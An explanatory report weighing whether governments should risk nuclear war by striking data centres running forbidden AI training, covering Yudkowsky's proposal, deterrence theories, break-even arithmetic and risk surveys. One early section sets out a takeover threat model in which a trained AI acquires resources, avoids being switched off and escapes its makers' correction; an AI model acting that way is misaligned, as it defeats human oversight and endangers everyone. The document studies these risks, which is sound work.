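# Whether stopping unsanctioned AI training is worth risking nuclear war

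## The proposal to risk war over AI training

Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Some researchers believe that a large enough training run will one day produce a system far more capable than people at nearly everything, and that such a system would probably kill everyone. They want governments to ban the largest runs by international agreement. One proposal is that, if a country ignores the ban and diplomacy fails, other countries should destroy the data centre by military force, even if that country has nuclear weapons. Whether this is worth the risk of nuclear war depends on how dangerous the training is, how much a strike would help, and how likely and how terrible the resulting war would be.

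The best-known statement of the proposal is an essay that Eliezer Yudkowsky published in TIME magazine in March 2023. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, and had by then worked on the dangers of advanced AI for some twenty years. He was responding to an open letter that asked AI developers to pause for six months, which he thought was far too short. He wrote that more than sixty years had passed between the first proposals for artificial intelligence and the systems of 2023, and that making a superhuman system safe, in the minimal sense that it does not kill everybody, could easily take half that long. He also argued that the work would have to succeed the first time, since nobody would be left to learn from a failure.

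So he asked for a worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, with no end date and no exemption for governments or armed forces. He might have exempted models trained purely on problems in biology, but he would drop that exemption if it complicated matters. Governments would shut down the large clusters of chips and cap the computing power that anyone may use to train a model. They would lower the cap over the years, because better algorithms get more out of the same computation. They would also track every sale of GPUs, the processors used to train AI.

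The essay became notorious for its passage on enforcement. Yudkowsky wrote that if intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, governments should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He wanted their diplomats to say openly that preventing extinction by AI is "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange", and that nuclear-armed allies are "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to make large training runs less likely.

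Many people who would never support an airstrike could agree that extinction is worse than nuclear war. That ranking is not enough to decide whether to accept some chance of nuclear war in order to reduce the chance of extinction, because the decision also depends on the size of those chances.

Many readers thought Yudkowsky was recommending nuclear attacks, and he answered them in follow-up posts. He meant a conventional strike, which he thought governments should carry out even if the country that owns the data centre has nuclear weapons and threatens to use them in reply. The "risk of nuclear exchange" was the risk that this country would then launch them. He supported keeping the taboo against the first use of nuclear weapons.

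Yudkowsky also argued that governments should announce the threat in advance. Suppose that Britain, the United States and China believed a large training run might kill their own populations, and that Russia started one, expecting to make them back down with a nuclear threat. If they would in fact attack anyway, Russia's mistake could start a war that a plain announcement might have prevented. He pointed out that this holds even if the training was never dangerous, because the argument depends on what the allies believe and would do. This is a good argument for a government to be open about its intentions once it has decided to strike, but it doesn't help a government decide whether to strike.

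Critics objected that treaties normally bind only the states that sign them, and Yudkowsky conceded that it would be extraordinary for an alliance to declare that it would strike a non-signatory. He cited as a precedent Israel's 1981 air attack on Osirak, an unfinished nuclear reactor in Iraq. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so the attack is weak evidence about strikes on nuclear-armed countries. Yudkowsky did not expect any government to adopt his plan.

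Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* described a different proposal, in which the world would threaten to use nuclear weapons on countries that refuse to stop their AI research. Yudkowsky did not propose this in the essay. The misreading is understandable, because he had not specified who would launch first, and a sentence that ranks something else above preventing nuclear war can sound like readiness to start one. Vice also made an objection that applies even if the first bomb is conventional. It argued that if China or the United States bombed a data centre on the other's soil, war would follow whatever the attacker intended, and that both sides already have nuclear weapons, whereas the dangerous AI was hypothetical.

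### Training runs and superintelligence

Proposals to stop AI by force focus on training because developers train the largest models at sites that are hard to hide. A model is a program with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers. During training, chips run examples through the model, measure how far its output is from the desired output, and adjust each number slightly to reduce the error, repeating this an enormous number of times. More computation has generally produced more capable models, so developers keep enlarging their training runs. The chips in a run must constantly exchange results, which gives developers a strong reason to pack them close together with very fast connections. The largest sites draw as much electricity as a city and turn nearly all of it into heat, so satellites or power suppliers would probably notice them.

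In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) put 2026 spending on computing clusters by America's biggest technology companies at about $670 billion, some 2 percent of US GDP, and the worldwide total for data centres at almost $1 trillion. Much of that money pays for running existing models. People who propose a ban think it could be feasible because only a handful of companies can afford the very largest training runs.

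Once training ends, the model is a file that its owners can copy to other sites. A government that wants to prevent a dangerous model by destroying hardware therefore has to attack before training ends, and has to guess what the run would have produced. Such an attack is a preventive strike, which responds to a danger that may come later, rather than a pre-emptive strike, which responds to an attack that is about to begin.

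Yudkowsky is warning about superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at nearly every task. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), the more common term in policy debates, means AI that roughly matches people at those tasks. The argument that superintelligence could kill everyone starts from how AI is trained. Developers don't write a model's aims into it. They reward behaviour they like, and training adjusts the model's parameters into some pattern that earns the reward. That pattern may give the model an aim that fits the developers' wishes during training but departs from them later, when the system meets situations that training never covered.

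An AI system could achieve almost any aim more easily with more resources, and more easily still if nobody could switch it off. Its makers may be able to notice and correct the problem while the system is no cleverer than they are, but if it is far cleverer, they may not notice, or may notice and be unable to stop it. People could die without any malice on the system's part if it put the things they live on to some other use. Critics dispute each of these steps, and specialists disagree widely about how likely the outcome is. The term AI catastrophe covers extinction of this kind and also a permanent loss of human control over the future.

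In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI, argue that superintelligence would lead to human extinction if it were built with anything like present techniques and no better understanding of AI than we have now. MIRI (2026) put it slightly more mildly in a May 2026 blog post, calling catastrophe "the most likely outcome" if anyone anywhere builds superhuman AI by present methods.

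In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI write out the treaty that the TIME essay only sketched. The agreement would halt the advance of dangerous AI capabilities but let people keep using today's safe applications. The halt would last until development can go ahead without the risks, including extinction, geopolitical instability and misuse. They think the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments put it into force today, but they admit that new methods of building AI could weaken it and that the political will to adopt it does not exist.

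### Enforcing a ban and stopping a rival

Unsanctioned training means a large training run that breaches such an agreement or takes place outside it. Until governments sign one, no run is unsanctioned in this sense, and an airstrike would have no agreement to enforce. Analysts in Washington have still discussed attacks on data centres, mainly out of concern that a rival, usually China, might get powerful AI first.

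The argument from extinction supports attacking a data centre only to enforce a ban that the attacker also obeys. A government enforcing such a ban has stopped its own large training runs, and would have to treat a forbidden run in an allied country as it would treat one in a hostile country. The same physical attack could also come from a government that wants to deny a rival an advantage and continues its own training. If superintelligence kills everyone no matter who builds it, an American strike on a Chinese data centre while American companies keep training would at best delay extinction. The United States would gain safety from Chinese domination. That may be worth a great deal, but it is worth less than the survival of the species and would justify a smaller risk of nuclear war.

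Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that China would need to see that the United States was not seeking an advantage, and that anyone who talked of arms races was a fool. In practice, a government could act both to protect humanity and to gain an advantage, and the country it attacked would have trouble telling the two motives apart. A state that has just lost a data centre to a foreign air force may not believe that the attacker was trying to protect humanity, particularly if the attacker was already ahead in AI.

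*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) proposes a theory of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither nuclear superpower would attack because both would perish. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit; Eric Schmidt once ran Google; Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that if a rival races towards superintelligence, a state may not survive, whether the rival loses control of the system or keeps control and can dominate everyone else. They therefore expect the threatened state to sabotage the project before it succeeds. Because the rival can foresee the sabotage, it has reason not to race.

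Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of increasingly severe measures that runs from espionage through covert sabotage, open cyberattack and physical attacks on data centres to wider hostilities. Strategists use "escalation" to mean the growth of a limited attack into a wider war. Hendrycks and colleagues consider physical attacks "likely unnecessary", because the milder measures should be enough. They are dismissive of an unenforced moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid, and each side would suspect the other of cheating and carry on in secret.

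"Superintelligence Strategy" is close to Yudkowsky's position on that point, but its proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), needs no treaty and does not depend on any state acting for humanity. Each state protects itself, and this is supposed to produce restraint. The paper also does not call for every country to stop. Under its strategy, the United States would compete in AI while deterring bids for a monopoly.

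Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the argument into three claims that lead to two conclusions, and reviews reasons to doubt the claims. Deterrence depends on several uncertain conditions. The watching state must detect a rival's project in time, see it as a mortal threat, and be ready to attack a nuclear power over it with means that would work. The rival must then believe all this and hold back.

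*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), published by the RAND Corporation, presents a formal model of the race between the United States and China. Its dominant equilibrium, a situation in which neither side can do better by changing course alone, is mutual sabotage. This seems gloomier than MAIM, where the threat of sabotage is meant to make sabotage itself rare. However, the result depends on what the author assumes each side wants, and the model cannot show that Washington and Beijing want those things.

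### The Stokes report

The idea of attacking data centres reached a much wider public in late summer 2026 through Jacob Stokes, a national security official under President Obama. Stokes now helps to run the Indo-Pacific programme of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In *Superpowers and AGI*, which CNAS published on 27 August, he takes no view on whether or when AGI will arrive. He supposes that it is imminent or already exists, and asks how the United States and China would behave.

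He ends with nine recommendations. Some concern diplomatic channels with China and better ways to track progress towards AGI, and in one he asks the government to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. In the fifth, he asks the government to run a scenario exercise on "when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI". In a scenario exercise, officials or experts play through an invented crisis to find out what decisions they would have to make. RAND has run several about AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series in which participants face an acute national security crisis on the road to advanced AI and work out what it means, in a discussion led by someone playing the president's national security adviser.

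Stokes discusses the means of intervention in the body of the report. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes him as saying that sabotage by infiltration or cyberattack "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". His last option is missiles and bombs, which he writes "would be the most dangerous and carry the most escalation risk". At an online event a week after publication, he added that agencies such as the Department of Defense should begin to assess what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. He included attacks on China before it has AGI, which would be preventive strikes in the strict sense.

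The headlines were mostly blunter. The *South China Morning Post* headline, as reproduced on the personal blog *Quick Luddite Notes*, was "US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first", which is a defensible summary of the report. Other outlets presented the strikes as a recommendation instead of an option to consider. TechRadar's headline was *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, and the headline of *Irrer Vorschlag* (2026), from the German site WinFuture, translates as "Crazy proposal: USA should bomb China's AGI data centres". An AI incident database at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has an AI-generated summary of the affair titled *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026).

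Stokes proposed that U.S. officials decide beforehand whether and when they would intervene. He included bombing among the options they should consider but did not recommend it. CNAS (2026) described the report as a study of how AGI would affect competition between the two countries.

Several of his findings weaken the case for a strike. He writes in CNAS's report that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to convert it into wealth and power, which might sometimes prove unworkable. He doubts that AGI is as much a guiding goal for China's AI community as it is for Silicon Valley. He also allows that AGI may not emerge suddenly or observably, in which case a president would have no clear moment to order a strike.

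None of this softened the response from Beijing. *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, a commentary in Global Times, a newspaper controlled by the Chinese Communist Party, called such strikes "a dangerous delusion" and likened talk of force against civilian infrastructure to terrorism. It pointed out that both countries are nuclear powers, emphasised CNAS's ties to officials in Washington, and warned that the think tank's extreme ideas could become policy. A party newspaper has its own reasons for outrage, but the commentary suggests that American planners would get little credit for having proposed only an exercise. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington non-profit, also criticised the idea, saying it would be "the height of recklessness" to strike data centres over how China might or might not use them in future.

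The two governments have meanwhile begun to talk about AI. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed it when they met in Beijing in May 2026, and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. After they met again in Washington in September, the American side announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). China's statement called the latter the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, September 2026). The next exchange is due by November. As the two governments have described them, neither the channel nor the dialogue limits training runs.

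## Setting up the comparison

Suppose talks of this kind produced a ban, a nuclear-armed country began a forbidden training run anyway, and the other signatories were considering a strike on its data centre. The strike would make an AI catastrophe less likely and a nuclear war more likely. Neither disaster would be certain with or without the strike, so the governments would be choosing between two gambles. The usual way to compare gambles is by expected value, which means multiplying the loss from each outcome by its probability, adding up the products, and choosing the option with the smaller total. Philosophers dispute whether this is a good guide to rare and enormous disasters, but the calculation does show what someone must believe to favour or oppose a strike.

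### The break-even war risk

Let C stand for the loss from an AI catastrophe and N for the loss from a nuclear war. Take some invented probabilities: AI catastrophe has a probability of 10 percent without the strike and 9 percent with it, and nuclear war 0.5 percent without the strike and 1.5 percent with it. The expected losses are then:

- without a strike: 10% × C + 0.5% × N
- with a strike: 9% × C + 1.5% × N + other costs

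The other costs include the people who die in the strike itself, the damage to relations with other countries, and the benefits of a model that might have turned out harmless. Subtract one line from the other, and the strike comes out ahead if 1% × C is greater than 1% × N plus the other costs. Most of the AI danger and some of the nuclear danger are there whatever the governments do, so they cancel. In general, a strike has the higher expected value when

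risk reduction × loss from AI catastrophe > added war risk × loss from nuclear war + other costs.

The risk reduction is the fall in the overall probability of AI catastrophe, and the added war risk is the rise in the probability of nuclear war. Now leave the other costs aside and divide both sides by the loss from nuclear war. The loss from AI catastrophe divided by the loss from nuclear war is the loss ratio, so the condition becomes

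added war risk < risk reduction × loss ratio.

The right-hand side is the break-even war risk. If the strike adds exactly that much risk of war, striking and holding back are equally good.

If a strike would reduce the risk of extinction by 1 percentage point and the loss ratio is 1.6, the break-even war risk is 1 × 1.6 = 1.6 percentage points, or about one chance in sixty. The ratio is 1.6 if we count only deaths among people now alive and assume that extinction would kill eight billion and a nuclear war five billion. A strike that added 1 point of war risk would then pass, and one that added 3 points would fail. Other costs equivalent to five million deaths, a thousandth of the loss from a nuclear war, would lower the break-even by 0.1 points to 1.5.

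Because the break-even risk of war is a product, an error in either input changes it by the same factor. Someone who overestimates the risk reduction tenfold will accept a risk of war ten times too high.

Strategists have used thresholds of this kind since the early Cold War. Daniel Ellsberg's RAND paper *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960) models the United States and the Soviet Union as each choosing between an all-out nuclear strike and waiting. The threshold is the probability of an enemy strike at which a country would be indifferent between the two. In that model each country fears the other's weapons, whereas a government considering bombing a data centre fears what the computers inside might produce.

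### Errors that spoil the comparison

The most common way to get a badly wrong answer is to use the total risk from AI instead of the reduction that a strike would bring. Somebody who thinks AI has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone might multiply 10 by 1.6 and conclude that 16 percentage points of added war risk would be acceptable. That would be right only if one strike removed the whole danger. But the country could rebuild, another country could train a similar model, or the run might never have produced anything dangerous. If the strike lowers the risk from 10 percent to 9 percent, the break-even is 1.6 points of added war risk.

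A similar mistake is to count the total risk of nuclear war instead of the risk a strike adds, which makes the strike look worse than it is. Nuclear war could happen without any strike on a data centre, over Taiwan for instance. If the probability over some period is 1 percent without the strike and 2 percent with it, the strike adds 1 percentage point. That is below the break-even of 1.6, though the total of 2 is above it. Both probabilities have to cover the same years.

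The risk of war without a strike may also depend on the AI race. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and if states put their survival first, then racing to build it makes war between great powers more likely. On that view, leaving a forbidden run alone also risks war, which reduces the added risk of a strike by the same amount. But this supports a strike only if the strike would calm the race. If the country that was struck rebuilt quickly and secretly, the race would continue between two countries that had already exchanged fire.

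Many arguments for a strike compare it only with doing nothing, but governments could also negotiate, impose sanctions, restrict the supply of chips, or wait. Suppose a strike would lower AI risk by 1 point and add 1.2 points of war risk, while sanctions would lower AI risk by 0.6 points and add 0.1 points of war risk. The strike is better than doing nothing, because the break-even is 1.6 points of war risk for each point of AI risk removed. Compared with sanctions, though, the strike lowers AI risk by only 0.4 points more, which justifies at most 0.4 × 1.6 = 0.64 points of added war risk, but it adds 1.1 points. Sanctions are therefore the better choice.

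Waiting can also have value. Suppose a training run has three months left, and two more months of talks have a one-in-three chance of ending it peacefully. If a strike would work just as well after those two months, waiting cuts the risk of war by a third without reducing safety. But governments would have to know how long the run had left.

Some alternatives don't involve stopping anyone's AI training. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, by making its AI systems more resilient and preparing to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. They don't present this as a way to win the race or to slow it. The strategy might help a good deal against a hostile country with better AI, but it offers much less against a superintelligence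 that nobody controls. Its value as an alternative therefore depends on which of these dangers the strike was supposed to prevent.

The remaining errors come from treating the two disasters as independent. A nuclear war could destroy the factories that make advanced chips and delay dangerous AI by decades. It could also push the survivors to build AI faster and with less care. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated* describes a war with Russia that largely destroys the economies of NATO countries and their chip supply. China would then dominate the world as AGI arrived, which the commenter thinks would make a permanent dictatorship much more likely.

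These effects can reverse the verdict. Suppose that a strike lowers the AI risk from 10 percent to 9 if no war follows, and that it has a 1.5 percent chance of starting a nuclear war:

| If a nuclear war follows, AI risk becomes | Overall AI risk with the strike | Risk reduction | Break-even war risk | Does a 1.5-point war risk pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (the war ends AI development) | 8.9% | 1.1 points | 1.8 points | Yes |
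| 9% (the war makes no difference) | 9.0% | 1.0 point | 1.6 points | Yes |
| 40% (the survivors race recklessly) | 9.5% | 0.5 points | 0.9 points | No |

The two losses also overlap, because AI might have killed the victims of a nuclear war anyway. In that case, the war only makes them die sooner. If catastrophe still has a 9 percent probability after the strike, the war's victims would otherwise have survived in 91 percent of cases, and the break-even rises only from 1.6 to about 1.8 points. If somebody thinks the strike lowers the risk from 95 percent to 94, the victims would have survived in only 6 percent of cases. Ignoring the years lost by dying sooner, the break-even is then 1.6 ÷ 0.06, or about 27 points.

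So the total AI risk does matter, though not in the way the common mistake assumes, and it matters a great deal to people who think catastrophe almost certain. This also makes their confidence dangerous, because if the true figures were 10 and 9 percent, someone who accepted 27 percentage points of added war risk would have accepted about fifteen times too much.

### A single strike and a standing threat

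The arithmetic so far concerns one strike on one data centre, but Yudkowsky's alliance and the deterrence regime of Hendrycks and colleagues both rely on a standing threat. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers such a regime and suggests that the threat alone might lead countries to police themselves, making sabotage unnecessary.

If the threat deters with probability d, the alliance runs the risk of a strike only in the remaining cases. The added war risk of the whole policy is therefore

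(1 − d) × war risk of a strike + risk from false alarms and bluffs.

Suppose that, over the next twenty years, one nuclear-armed country would start a forbidden run unless deterred. Stopping the run, by threat or by strike, lowers the AI risk by 1 point, and a strike adds 5 points of war risk. With a loss ratio of 1.6, the lower AI risk justifies at most 1.6 points of war risk, so a strike fails the test by a wide margin. A threat with an 80 percent chance of deterring the country leads to a strike 20 percent of the time. It therefore adds 0.2 × 5 = 1 point of war risk and passes. The threat breaks even at a 68 percent chance of deterrence.

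An alliance that stands ready to attack for twenty years may also attack by mistake. If the chance of striking a data centre that is complying with the ban is 1 in 200 each year, the chance of at least one such strike over the period is nearly 10 percent. If each mistaken strike adds 5 percentage points to the risk of nuclear war, the possibility of mistakes adds about half a point overall without reducing the risk from AI. If the yearly chance is 1 in 100, it adds about 0.9 points.

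A bluffing alliance never carries out its threat, but its bluff can still cause a war if somebody calls it, because both sides may put their forces on alert before the alliance backs down. Suppose the bluff deters half the time, and each time it fails, the resulting crisis adds 2 percentage points to the risk of war.

| Policy | Risk reduction (points) | Break-even war risk (points) | Added war risk (points) |
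|---|---|---|---|
| Strike without a prior threat | 1.0 | 1.6 | 5.0 |
| Threat that deters at 80%, followed by a strike if it fails | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| The same threat, with a 1-in-200 yearly chance of a mistaken strike | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| The same threat, with a 1-in-100 yearly chance of a mistaken strike | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Bluff that deters at 50% | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

Under the policies that pass, once the rival has defied the threat, the alliance faces the choice in the top row of the table, and these numbers favor backing down. A rival that can do the same calculation will expect this, which makes the 80 percent chance of deterrence hard to believe. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, the text of a 1959 lecture, treated this as the central difficulty with threats, since carrying them out usually harms the threatener. He listed four ways to make threats plausible: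 binding oneself irrevocably, staking something that one would forfeit by backing down, leaving the victim unsure what would be rational, and appearing (or being) irrational.

None of these is attractive here. An alliance that had bound itself irrevocably could not call off a strike when the evidence began to look doubtful, so its threat would be more credible but it would make more mistaken attacks. The better answer to Ellsberg's problem is for the alliance to mean its threat. If its members sincerely thought extinction ten times as bad as nuclear war, their break-even would be 10 points, a strike that added 5 points would be worth carrying out, and the threat would need none of these devices. The rival would still have to know that they believed this, which is a reason for the openness Yudkowsky wanted.

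It is very hard to say how often a threat would deter. Delaney attempts an estimate for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, with China threatening an American project. Delaney gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect a lone American superintelligence to strip it of nearly all power, a 60 percent chance that it will then delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down if both happen. The product is about 25 percent. These are one analyst's judgements, and the last is the chance of yielding after attacks have begun, not of being deterred beforehand. Still, 25 percent is far below the 68 percent that the example requires.

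One problem is that a threat needs a clear trigger. Delaney notes that a country could enlarge its training runs in small steps, so that no single step seemed worth a war. Delaney also gives the counterargument that vague threats can deter. Nobody knows exactly what a Russian drone would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, yet Russia is probably more careful than it would be if incursions always went unpunished. The lack of a clear trigger is a bigger worry for mistaken strikes than for deterrence. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that intelligence about a rival's progress is unlikely to be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold for an attack. A treaty with a numerical limit on computing power would provide a threshold, but inspectors or spies would still have to establish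 that someone had crossed it.

The mix of available threats may also become more dangerous over time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, favours deterrence over racing because deterrence slows both sides. They warn, however, that AI projects could become so well protected that covert sabotage no longer works. That would leave missile attacks as the only threat, which they think would be dangerously unstable. In the example, the 5 points of war risk would then apply to every failure of deterrence, because there would be no milder step to try first.

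### What game models add

The calculation above assigns a probability to the rival's behaviour, whereas game theory tries to derive that behaviour from what each side wants. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses game theory to contrast a nuclear standoff with a race to AGI. In the standoff, a country that waits survives, because the threat of retaliation deters attack. A first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is greater than (I + (1 − π)D) / π, where π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the loss from the disaster if it fails, and I is the loss from the attempt itself. If I is zero, a strike with an even chance of success needs a prize as large as the disaster, and one with a 1-in-10 chance needs a prize nine times as large. The required prize grows with D, so a worse war gives a stronger reason to wait.

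In that paper's version of the AGI race, waiting does not make a country safer. A country that holds back suffers as much as any other if its rival's system goes wrong, so the size of the disaster does not affect the decision to go ahead. A strike on a data centre differs from both situations. Waiting may be fatal, as in the race, but the strike is meant to change the probability of the AI disaster, so the sizes of both disasters stay in the break-even rule.

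*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) examines when two countries would restrain themselves without being forced. Each chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, between steady development and an accelerated programme that neglects safety. One country always reaches AGI first and gains A, while the other gains a smaller amount, B. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the steady country has a smaller chance, x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents catastrophe and other shared dangers.

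If the other country is accelerating, c is already lost and accelerating is the better choice. If the other country is steady, accelerating raises the chance of being first from one half to 1 − x, a gain worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), but brings on the cost c. The outcome depends on whether the gain is larger than c. Suppose A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.2, so the gain is 24. If c is 10, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does. Both accelerate and get 50 each, though they would have got 60 each by staying steady. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best move leaves both worse off. If c is 40, accelerating against a steady rival brings 44 instead of 60, so neither country wants to change if both are steady, and neither wants to change if both are accelerating. Economists call this a coordination game, and the countries in it need assurance about each other. Katzke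 and Futerman reach a similar conclusion, describing the race as a "trust dilemma".

A government that would risk nuclear war to stop a training run must think the harm to both countries is enormous. If its rival thought so too, both would be in the coordination game, and inspections that let each see what the other was doing might be enough to stop the race. A strike becomes relevant mainly when the rival thinks the harm is small. Abraham and colleagues rule that case out by assuming that both countries have the same information and the same view of the risks, and they leave differing perceptions to later work. The countries in their model also cannot sabotage or attack each other.

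The game then runs for many rounds. In each round there is some chance that AGI arrives and ends the game, and until then AI brings smaller returns. Restraint is easier to sustain when AGI is a long way off. In the example with a cost of 10, accelerating against a steady rival gains 14. If AGI has a 20 percent chance of arriving in each round, and each country sticks to one course throughout, restraint holds as long as steady development earns at least 3.5 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50 percent, it has to earn at least 14 more. Governments are most likely to consider a strike when they think AGI is close, which is also when voluntary restraint is weakest.

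Root includes attacks in the game, starting with a single round of mutual sabotage that reduces both sides' economic growth. He then adds, in turn, "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might bring, repeated rounds, and pre-emptive strikes, and each addition makes the rivalry less stable. Abraham and colleagues found that repetition had the opposite effect for patient players, probably because the two models assume different payoffs. Cooperation becomes possible in Root's model once he includes dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse or loss of control of AI.

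The players in Root's model are rivals who sabotage and strike for their own advantage, so it doesn't describe an alliance enforcing a ban that its own members obey. But the model is relevant to the war risk that a standing threat adds. If the option to strike is enough to make each side more fearful and competitive, the threat raises the risk of war even in years when nobody breaks the ban or raises a false alarm, an effect the table above doesn't include.

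## How likely is AI catastrophe if the training goes ahead?

The worked examples so far start from a 10 percent chance of AI catastrophe, but published estimates range from a small fraction of 1 percent to near-certainty. All of them are judgements, because no AI catastrophe has happened and there are no past cases from which to calculate a rate. Most also cover all AI development over decades, while a government considering a strike needs to know the danger from one particular training run.

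### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the largest surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI venues. It has run four since 2016. In 2023 it surveyed 2,778 researchers and asked some of them for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which is close to what this report means by AI catastrophe. The median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent.

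The newest round is AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* (September 2026), for which the team collected answers in December 2024. The figures here come from Portfolio's Hungarian article on the results, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The team wrote to 19,874 addresses, and about 10 percent of the recipients replied. After the team removed people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 respondents remained. On the same question, the median doubled to 10 percent and the mean rose to 18.3 percent. Across three pooled versions of the question, 51 percent of respondents put the chance at 10 percent or more, and 26 percent at 25 percent or more.

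The mean is much higher than the median because a minority of respondents gave very high probabilities. A government that trusted every respondent equally should use the mean in an expected-value calculation, since it would average conflicting probabilities to combine them. Most press reports lead with the median.

Nine in ten people invited did not reply, and they may think differently from those who did. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 round. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports his complaint that many of the questions take an "AI-doomer" perspective, and that some tell respondents to assume that machines will outperform people at everything. The extinction question makes no such assumption, but people who find the subject silly are probably less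 likely to finish the questionnaire. The sample may also be biased the other way. AI Impacts thinks it has too few researchers from the leading companies, which publish less than they used to, and some of those researchers are very worried.

The wording of the question also matters a good deal. In 2023 Grace's team asked a different group of respondents about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by human inability to control advanced AI. The median was 10 percent, compared with 5 percent for the general question, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. But loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Another version added a limit of 100 years, and the median was still 5 percent. Respondents seem to have used round numbers to express a level of worry, so their answers aren't precise enough for a calculation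 that depends on the difference between 5 and 10 percent.

### The persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 to try to improve on one-off questionnaires. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) describes how it recruited 80 experts on subjects such as AI and nuclear war, and 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier prediction contests. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy and for persuasive arguments.

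They defined extinction as a fall in the world's population below 5,000, and catastrophe as the death of at least 10 percent of humanity within five years. These were the median forecasts for 2100, with the right-hand column showing specialists in the danger concerned:

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills at least 10% of people | 2.1% | 12% |
| Nuclear war kills at least 10% of people | 4% | 8% |
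| AI causes extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear war causes extinction | 0.074% | 0.55% |

IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* cites the tournament for an extinction risk from AI "near 3 per cent". That was the specialists' estimate, and the superforecasters' was one-eighth as high. Both groups thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. They disagreed about disasters that most people would survive, for which the superforecasters thought nuclear war was the greater threat.

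Months of argument barely narrowed the gap on AI. Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried again in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, in which 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics discussed the risk for eight weeks. Afterwards, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 percent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 percent. But when asked about a wider class of severe outcomes over the next thousand years, the groups answered about 40 and 30 percent. A lot of the disagreement was therefore about how soon AI would become powerful.

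The superforecasters' proven skill is only a limited reason to side with them, because they proved it mostly on questions about the next year or so, where they could learn from their mistakes. They did badly on AI. Their median date for an AI system reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2035, and the experts' was 2030, but it happened in July 2025. When the institute checked the tournament's short-range questions, it found no clear link between how accurate people had been and how high they put the risk of extinction. Sceptics who were wrong about the pace of AI could still be right about its danger, but their case relied partly on powerful AI being a long way off.

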